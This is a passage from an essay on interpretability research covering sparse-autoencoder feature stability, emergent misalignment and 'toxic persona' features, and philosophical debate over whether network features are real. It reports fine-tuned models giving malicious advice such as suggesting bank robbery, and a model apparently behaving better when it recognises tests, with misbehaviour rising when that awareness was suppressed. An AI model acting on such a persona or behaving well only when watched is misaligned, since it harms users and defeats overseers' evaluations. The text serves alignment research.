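If a feature belongs to the network and not to one run of an SAE, removing it should have the same effect whichever SAE found it. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image-processing networks. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed and paired their features by direction. Li then removed a feature, separately removed its partner in another SAE, and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the first feature.

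In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. Almost no pairs passed in the controls. When Li matched features to an SAE with random decoder directions, for example, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. The 70% came from the smallest dictionary, and the 12% came from an earlier layer where more than 500 features were active at a time. Language models may give different results.

Similar directions aren't enough for a pair to pass. Li shows that the mismatch between what two features contribute at the layer itself is

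$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the similarity of their directions, $\rho$ is the similarity of their activations across the image, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. Take two features with a similarity of 0.7 in direction, the threshold that Paulo and Belrose and others use for calling features the same. Even if both are active in exactly the same places with equal strength, the mismatch is 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6, far above the limit of 0.25. Li applied that limit at the layer and found that it correctly predicted the result at the output for about 99% of pairs. Many of the features that earlier studies counted as recurring would therefore probably fail a test of whether they do the same thing.

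In the best setting, 368 of 640 sampled features passed with their partners in all four other SAEs. This is much better evidence than a similar direction alone that these features belong to the network, but it doesn't show that later layers use them as units.

### A toxic persona

Emergent misalignment is a striking case of one direction that seems to govern many behaviours. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the language model GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result with incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

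They used an SAE with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside the model, and picked the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent. The strongest of the ten is active mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the toxic persona feature. Adding its direction made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Among the models they examined, the rise in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned. Its activation rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, too few to produce any misbehaviour on their test questions.

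In psychometric terms, the fine-tuned models correspond to the people tested, the kinds of misbehaviour are the indicators, and the toxic persona is a possible common cause. It would explain why a model that learned to give bad advice about cars also recommends crime.

Other researchers found similar directions. Chen and colleagues (2025) instructed models to be evil and then to be kind, and used the difference in activations to define a "persona vector". They found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models along such vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the vector is the difference between average activations at the layer where steering has the strongest effect. It is therefore a writing direction in Haufe and colleagues' sense, and it will also include anything else that differs between evil and kind answers, such as rudeness. Vetter, Kaczér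 and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered four openly available models with single SAE features and produced misbehaviour in up to 62% of answers. They could also return misaligned models almost to normal.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of a network that write such a direction. They fine-tuned a small model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, by how much they contributed to a misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five every time. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's:

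| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Overlap this large would almost never happen by chance, and the drop in misbehaviour shows that the heads matter. But the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The researchers also calculated all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, so some of the overlap may come from the shared texts.

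### One direction or several?

A common cause should be the same whichever training data set it off. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that the misalignment directions of models trained on different data were very similar, mostly above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this depends on the format of the data. The datasets that Soligo and colleagues compared all consist of people asking for advice. Li and colleagues added insecure code, and also rewrote bad medical advice and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences as computer code:

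| Base model | Training data compared | Average similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

They also tried to repair the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it increased them to 15.3%. This is hard to reconcile with a single direction causing all emergent misalignment, although the models trained on advice could still share a cause. Haseeb and Tahir's three datasets all consist of advice.

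Li and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves more on prompts closer to its training data, with distance measured in the original model's activations. The average rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that they only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona. The result does count against a persona that is either on or off. But a persona feature could be more active on prompts that resemble the training data, and misbehaviour would then fade with distance even if the feature caused all of it. Deciding between these explanations would require checking whether distance still predicts misbehaviour when the persona feature is held fixed.

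Quick recovery doesn't settle whether a feature direction causes misbehaviour either. Wang and colleagues took a model that misbehaved after training on insecure code and nearly eliminated this by training it on just 120 examples of secure code, as we might expect if the misbehaviour had a single cause. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly quick recoveries in other models but traces them largely to the lengths of the training answers. When the answers were equal in length, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper also finds only limited evidence of a stable internal signature of misalignment.

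### Testing the persona with proportionality

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's condition for questionnaires suggests a sharper test. None of the papers on emergent misalignment described here applies it, so what follows is a proposal, not an established method. Let $\Delta_{ki}$ be the change that intervention $k$ makes to misbehaviour $i$, such as the rate of illegal recommendations. If every intervention works only through one persona variable, then

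$$\Delta_{ki} = \lambda_i\,\delta_k ,$$

where $\delta_k$ is how much the intervention raises the variable and $\lambda_i$ is the loading of that misbehaviour. The ratio between the changes in any two misbehaviours is then $\lambda_i/\lambda_j$, whatever the intervention. For example, if fine-tuning on medical advice adds 20 percentage points to illegal recommendations and 10 to factual errors, steering that adds 30 points to illegal recommendations must add 15 to factual errors.

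Ten features and six kinds of misbehaviour would give 60 measured changes. Under the model, 15 numbers determine all 60, because one of the 16 $\lambda$s and $\delta$s only sets the scale. That leaves 45 restrictions to test. Researchers with access to a language model could run all of these interventions in an afternoon.

Wang and colleagues have published results that bear on the test. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. One variable can't produce both results. If factual errors don't load on the variable, nothing that works only through it can increase them, and if they do, the toxic persona feature should have increased them too.

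The fine-tuned models also differ from one another in how they misbehave, so a defender of the common cause can't explain all the differences as side effects of steering with the sarcasm feature. Models trained on subtly wrong advice are less likely to recommend illegal actions than those trained on obviously wrong advice, though they misbehave slightly more overall. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matches that of any single feature. One variable is therefore unlikely to account for all emergent misalignment, even among models trained on advice.

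A formal test would have to account for the fact that percentages can't fall below zero or rise above 100. Suppose that a model shows one misbehaviour in 4.7% of answers and another in 0.7%, and that a persona variable raises the log-odds of both equally. If it raises the log-odds by two, the rates become 27% and 4.7%, and the ratio of the increases is about 5 to 1. If it raises them by four instead, the rates become 73% and 27%, and the ratio is less than 3 to 1. The condition therefore fails for percentages even though one variable causes both increases, but it holds for log-odds. A grader that is stricter about some misbehaviours than others could also distort the ratios. When Li and colleagues compared a language model's scores for misbehaviour with human scores, the correlation was only about 0.6. Neither problem explains why the toxic persona feature and the sarcasm feature have such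 different effects.

### Can features set each other off?

If there is no single persona variable, the ten features might still cluster because they activate one another, like symptoms in a psychometric network model. But features in one SAE can't influence one another directly, because the encoder calculates them all from the same activation vector. Within a single pass, a feature can affect only later layers, so two features can activate each other only through the text the model writes. For example, a model might write a sarcastic sentence, process it as input, and then continue in the voice of a villain, which makes more sarcasm likely.

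Researchers can break this loop by giving the model a fixed text instead of letting it write its own. Haseeb and Tahir did this in one experiment that measured how strongly a model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one. They replaced the output of the three shared heads in one fine-tuned model with the output of the same heads in another. On average, this reproduced between 59% and 119% of the original heads' effect on the preference. Feedback through the model's own writing can't explain this result, so at least part of the tendency exists before the model writes anything. The loop could still strengthen that tendency in long answers.

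The simplest explanation that fits the evidence is that fine-tuning raises several features at once. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones that make bad advice more likely. Obviously wrong advice mostly activates the sarcasm features, and subtly wrong advice activates one for understatement. On this account, the training data are a common cause of the features, which separately cause different misbehaviours. The toxic persona would then be one important cause among several, and a score for overall misalignment would be a composite like socioeconomic status.

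Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the features interact. Researchers should be able to find out by steering with the toxic persona feature while holding the sarcasm features at their usual levels. If the toxic persona feature then caused less misbehaviour than it does when the sarcasm features are free to change, some of its effect must normally pass through them.

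## Are network features real entities, real patterns or useful fictions?

Two researchers can agree on what happens when they edit a direction and still disagree about whether the network has a feature there. Realists think a network has its features before anyone trains a dictionary to find them, so the dictionary can identify them correctly or incorrectly. Others think features are patterns we can describe in several equally good ways, and still others think they are tools to be judged only by whether they work.

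### What realists believe

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define a feature as a fundamental unit of a network's representations, one that can't be broken down into simpler independent factors. This is entity realism applied to networks, because the definition doesn't refer to a method or an observer, and they allow for features that no human could interpret.

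One can be a realist about only some features. A 2023 report in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread offered an "existence proof" that several dictionary features are causal units with specific functions. The claim that a network's entire computation consists of interpretable features, each with its own direction, is much stronger. The 2024 essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that many research plans relied on this stronger claim without stating it. For example, a plan to make a network safe by listing all its features and checking each one would work only if the list were complete. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind, who wrote the essay, later said that this "SAE realism" had been extremely widespread among interpretability researchers but had become much less so.

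Whether a feature exists is a separate question from what it represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use the philosophical terms "vehicle" for the thing inside the network, such as a direction, and "content" for what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for activations to represent a property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, paraphrase them roughly as follows:

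- Information: a probe can detect the property from the activations.
- Use: removing this information makes the network worse at tasks that depend on it.
- Misrepresentation: inserting the information on an input that lacks the property makes the network more likely to treat the input as having it.

Suppose that a feature is active on Arabic text, that removing it makes the network worse at predicting Arabic words, and that adding it to an English text makes the network continue in Arabic. Persian uses nearly the same alphabet, so the feature may be active on Persian text too. It could then be misrepresenting Persian as Arabic or correctly representing the script. To find out which, researchers could look at what the activation does. If it makes the network predict Arabic words in a Persian text, the feature probably represents the language and is active there by mistake. If it only makes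 the network predict letters from that alphabet, the feature probably represents the script.

The direction exists and has effects whether or not its label is correct, so a wrong label is no evidence against a feature's existence. Whether a feature meets the condition of use also depends on which part of the network we examine. In the neutrino network, one head used the brightness feature and another did not.

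### Would success be a miracle?

The best-known argument for scientific realism is the no-miracles argument. In Hilary Putnam's words, realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If there were no electrons, it would be a remarkable coincidence that theories about electrons predict so much so accurately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this argument to a trained network, which they treat as a kind of theory because it accurately predicts data it wasn't trained on. Its accuracy would be a miracle, they argue, if its representations didn't correspond at least roughly to things in the world. They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of the network. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and these activations meet Harding's conditions, it probably matches the network's own algorithm. They conclude that we should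 be realists about features and that the correct explanation is unique.

The first application supports a different conclusion from the one a realist about features needs. A network trained on nineteenth-century physics textbooks would probably develop a feature for the aether, the substance that physicists then thought carried light waves. The feature would be real even though the aether isn't. Conversely, a network could track the world very well without using separate features to do it.

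The application to explanations is more relevant, but it faces a problem with base rates. Suppose one in a thousand possible explanations is true, and a false one has a 2% chance of passing our tests. About 20 false explanations will then pass for every true one, so an explanation that passes is still probably false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer to a version of the argument by Dawid and Hartmann (2016) that avoids this mistake by considering how often theories in a field succeed. If a share $R$ of all proposed explanations pass, and false ones pass with probability $k$, at most $k/R$ of those that pass are false. With $R$ at 40% and $k$ at 2%, at least 95% of the explanations that pass are true.

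The argument is therefore only as good as our reasons for thinking that $k$ is small. It doesn't seem to be small for the usual tests of dictionary features, since random networks and random dictionaries can also do well on several of them. Predicting every layer's activations is a much harder test. But the example Ayonrinde and Jaburi give of an explanation that passes it is for modular arithmetic, and they acknowledge that other explanations do less well when researchers substitute them for part of the network.

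Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a dictionary's features are the only correct set. In the earlier base64 example, two dictionaries reconstruct the activations without error. They can't both contain the network's one true set of features, so if their success isn't a miracle, it must have another explanation.

### The aether and the agreement of experts

Another objection, the pessimistic induction, comes from the history of science. Many successful theories posited things that don't exist. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel treated light as a wave in the aether. His theory implied that the shadow of a small round disc has a bright spot at its centre, which seemed absurd until an experiment confirmed it. The no-miracles argument relies on this kind of surprising success.

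A dictionary feature could be like the aether, a false posit in an otherwise largely accurate account. A realist can answer that interpretability researchers can remove a direction and see what happens, which physicists could never do with the aether. This is a good answer when the removal has a specific effect that recurs with other dictionaries. But the case of the aether still counts against inferring that features are real from successful prediction alone.

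Realists can also appeal to convergence. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow larger and predict better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the networks may be converging on the true structure of whatever generates their data.

But agreement is weak evidence if the parties share their sources. Physicists in several countries agreed about the aether partly because they had learned the same theories. Olah and Jermyn similarly warn in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that some methods produce striking pictures of what a network attends to in an image, but much of the structure in these pictures comes from the image, not the network. Networks trained on much the same internet text may likewise agree because of the text.

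Convergence of this kind is also weak evidence about individual features, because researchers usually measure it by checking whether two networks represent the same inputs as similar. Rotating all of one network's activation vectors changes their directions but not the distances between them, so the measured agreement stays the same.

### Can a feature be missed if there are no true features?

Interpretability researchers say that a dictionary recovered a feature, missed it, or absorbed it into another. This seems to presuppose a right answer, as does saying that John and Jane were ranked wrongly on intelligence. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, acknowledge that the success of SAEs is hard to measure because researchers have a limited understanding of the true features in realistic networks. They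 propose comparing SAEs, on specific tasks, with dictionaries that researchers build from concepts they already know to be relevant.

An instrumentalist can restate most of this talk in the same way, without mentioning a true dictionary. "The dictionary missed a feature" becomes "adding an entry would improve our predictions of what the network does". Absorption becomes a false prediction, such as that removing the feature for words starting with L would stop the network from spelling "lion" correctly.

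This view works better for networks than for minds. Unlike an activation vector, a factor has a part that test scores don't determine, and only a realist can say that we are wrong about that part. If two dictionaries gave the same predictions for every input and every possible edit, it's hard to see what a realist would mean by insisting that only one of them was correct.

The argument from error therefore does not strongly support realism about a particular dictionary. But an instrumentalist who wants correct predictions about every possible edit has accepted that the network has a causal structure, which is most of what many realists care about.

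### Features as real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a position between these two. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern in some data is real if a description that uses it is shorter than listing the data bit by bit. The description may leave out some noise, and a useful pattern also lets us predict new data. For example, suppose a row of 1,000 dots alternates between ten black and ten white, apart from ten dots of the wrong colour. The full list takes 1,000 bits. The rule takes a few dozen bits and each exception about ten more, so the stripes count as real even though the row doesn't follow them exactly.

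Dictionary features can pass this test easily. GPT-2's activation vector has 768 coordinates, which take 6,144 bits at eight bits each. Specifying which 64 of an SAE's 16,384 entries are active takes about 600 bits, and recording their strengths takes another 512. The total is less than a fifth of the original length, excluding the reconstruction error and the bits needed to store the dictionary once.

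But incompatible dictionaries can pass equally well. In the network that represents three colours and three shapes, if all nine combinations are equally common, naming a colour and then a shape takes $\log_2 3 + \log_2 3 = 3.17$ bits, and naming one of the nine combinations also takes $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. New data might distinguish the two dictionaries. If a fourth shape appears, the dictionary of colours and shapes needs one new entry, while the dictionary of combinations needs three. But no such test will distinguish two dictionaries that differ only in how they divide up a circle representing the time of day.

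Dennett accepted that two different patterns in the same data can be equally real. Williams and colleagues take a similar view of networks. They reject the assumption of "One True Decomposition" and point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. On this view, a larger dictionary that splits one feature into several isn't necessarily a problem. That seems right for splitting, because a feature for dogs and features for breeds of dog can all be accurate. The view is less convincing for a set of directions and a rotated version of that set, which aren't different levels because neither is made up of the other in the way that an organ is made up of cells.

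Compression also says nothing about causes. By Dennett's test, g is a real pattern in test scores whether or not it produces them.

In 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published an exchange about real patterns in language models. The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald had argued that grammatical structure is a real pattern in both people and language models, even if no circuit in either corresponds to it. Nefdt and Ladyman objected that in Dennett's standard example, a computer simulation called the Game of Life, a few simple rules produce complex moving shapes, whereas Futrell and Mahowald use a tidy theory to describe a messy system.

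Futrell and Mahowald's reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), suggests beliefs as a better comparison. You believe that the moon is not made of cheese, although you may never have thought about it, and probably no single thing in your head is this belief. Attributing it to you still helps predict what you will say.

This is a good defence of grammar as a description of language models, but it gives little support to the claim that a particular direction is a feature. If a pattern can be real without any single mechanism behind it, showing that a network follows a grammatical rule doesn't show that it has a feature for the rule. Futrell and Mahowald themselves warn that an interpretability method that is too flexible can find structure that isn't there.

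### Is only the structure real?

The philosopher John Worrall answered the pessimistic induction in 1989 with structural realism. Physicists abandoned the aether but kept Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects. Worrall concluded that successful theories tend to be right about structure even when they are wrong about what has that structure.

For networks, the structure could be a subspace, or the relations between points in it. For the days of the week, it would be the circle and the plane it lies in, but not the directions an SAE uses to cover the circle. The best argument for this view is that it commits us only to what different dictionaries have in common. It fits the finding that GPT-2's unstable features span a recurring subspace, and the kind of convergence that Huh and colleagues describe.

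A structural realist can avoid error by claiming very little, though. Saying that the subspace of GPT-2's unstable features is real tells us little about how the network works, because the subspace is so large that a random one of the same size would capture about 59 to 65% of the squared length of an average vector.

A single direction can also matter more than the others around it. Suppose a later layer reads only the direction that distinguishes noon from midnight in the plane for the time of day, and uses it to predict whether shops are open. If we treated all directions in the plane as equivalent, we would miss the role that only this one has. Structural realism therefore seems right about features that differ between dictionaries and have no known role of their own, but too cautious about directions that the network has been shown to read.

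Few researchers have explicitly adopted this position. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified five papers on representations and interpretability by their philosophical assumptions and found none that were structural realist. Three of the papers treated structure as something researchers impose. Because one person classified only five papers, this is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

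### Judging features by their use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a more practical approach in late 2025. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team has given up pursuing a complete account of how networks work and now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests chosen to track a real safety goal. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

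The team's experience with SAEs was a major reason. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations with few active features, but could not easily tell what the improvements meant. Practical tests were more informative. The researchers had expected probes built on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. SAEs did help researchers discover things nobody was looking for, for example that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place. The team still thought SAEs had some use, but not enough to justify the effort, so it reduced its work on them.

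This approach is a policy for choosing research, so a realist could adopt it without treating features as fictions. But it does show how far researchers can get without settling whether features are real. The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on the existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs didn't improve on this simple form of steering.

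The example also shows the limits of instrumentalism. The 8% is worrying because it may indicate how the model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. This reading is right only if subtracting the direction removed the model's awareness of being tested and little else. If the direction also represented caution, for example, subtracting it may have caused some of the bad behaviour. To use the result, we need to know what the direction represents. An instrumentalist can try to find out by comparing the 8% with the model's behaviour in ordinary use, but the test was supposed to predict that behaviour.

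*The pragmatic interpretability trap* also objects that if researchers keep whatever methods beat the alternatives on a task, they will keep methods that score well, which need not improve understanding. The DeepMind team replies in part that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others had to discover it. This answers the objection when someone knows the right answer in advance, but nobody knows a new model's actual goals in advance.

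### Must a network's features form a dictionary?

Some interpretability researchers question whether features add up to the activation vector, an assumption that realists and their critics often share. The assumption doesn't follow even if every feature is a number that a circuit can read along a direction.

Suppose a network represents "cold" along (1, 0), "large" along (0, 1) and Moscow along (0.8, 0.6). When the text mentions Moscow, the activation vector is (0.8, 0.6). One circuit reads the Moscow direction, gets 1, and retrieves facts about the city. Another reads the cold direction, gets 0.8, and makes words like "coat" more likely, as it would for a text about January. A third reads the large direction and gets 0.6. The network uses all three features. But if we multiply each direction by its value and add the results, we get (1.6, 1.2), twice the actual vector.

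A dictionary therefore has to omit some of these features or get their values wrong. An SAE would favour the Moscow feature, because using it takes a total activation of 1 instead of 1.4. The circuit for coats would then seem to have separate inputs from Moscow, Oslo and every other cold place. We could keep all three features by halving their activations, but then none of the values would match what the circuits read.

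In this small example, "Moscow" is just a combination of cold and large, so one could treat those two as the real units. In a real network, with perhaps fifty attributes and a thousand cities, that approach would make a circuit that stores facts about one city seem to need fifty inputs, when it reads a single direction. It may be better to start with the circuits and work out which directions each one reads and writes. Nobody knows how common such cases are, but different circuits have no obvious reason to share a single dictionary.

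*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* draws on Dennett's idea of tacit representation to raise the further possibility that a network has knowledge for which it has no feature. A chess program may represent the board explicitly, but it doesn't need to represent the rule for how knights move if it is built to generate only legal knight moves. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because if applying a rule always meant looking up another rule, the program would never make a move. A dangerous disposition could also be tacit, and then even a perfect list of the network's features would not include it.
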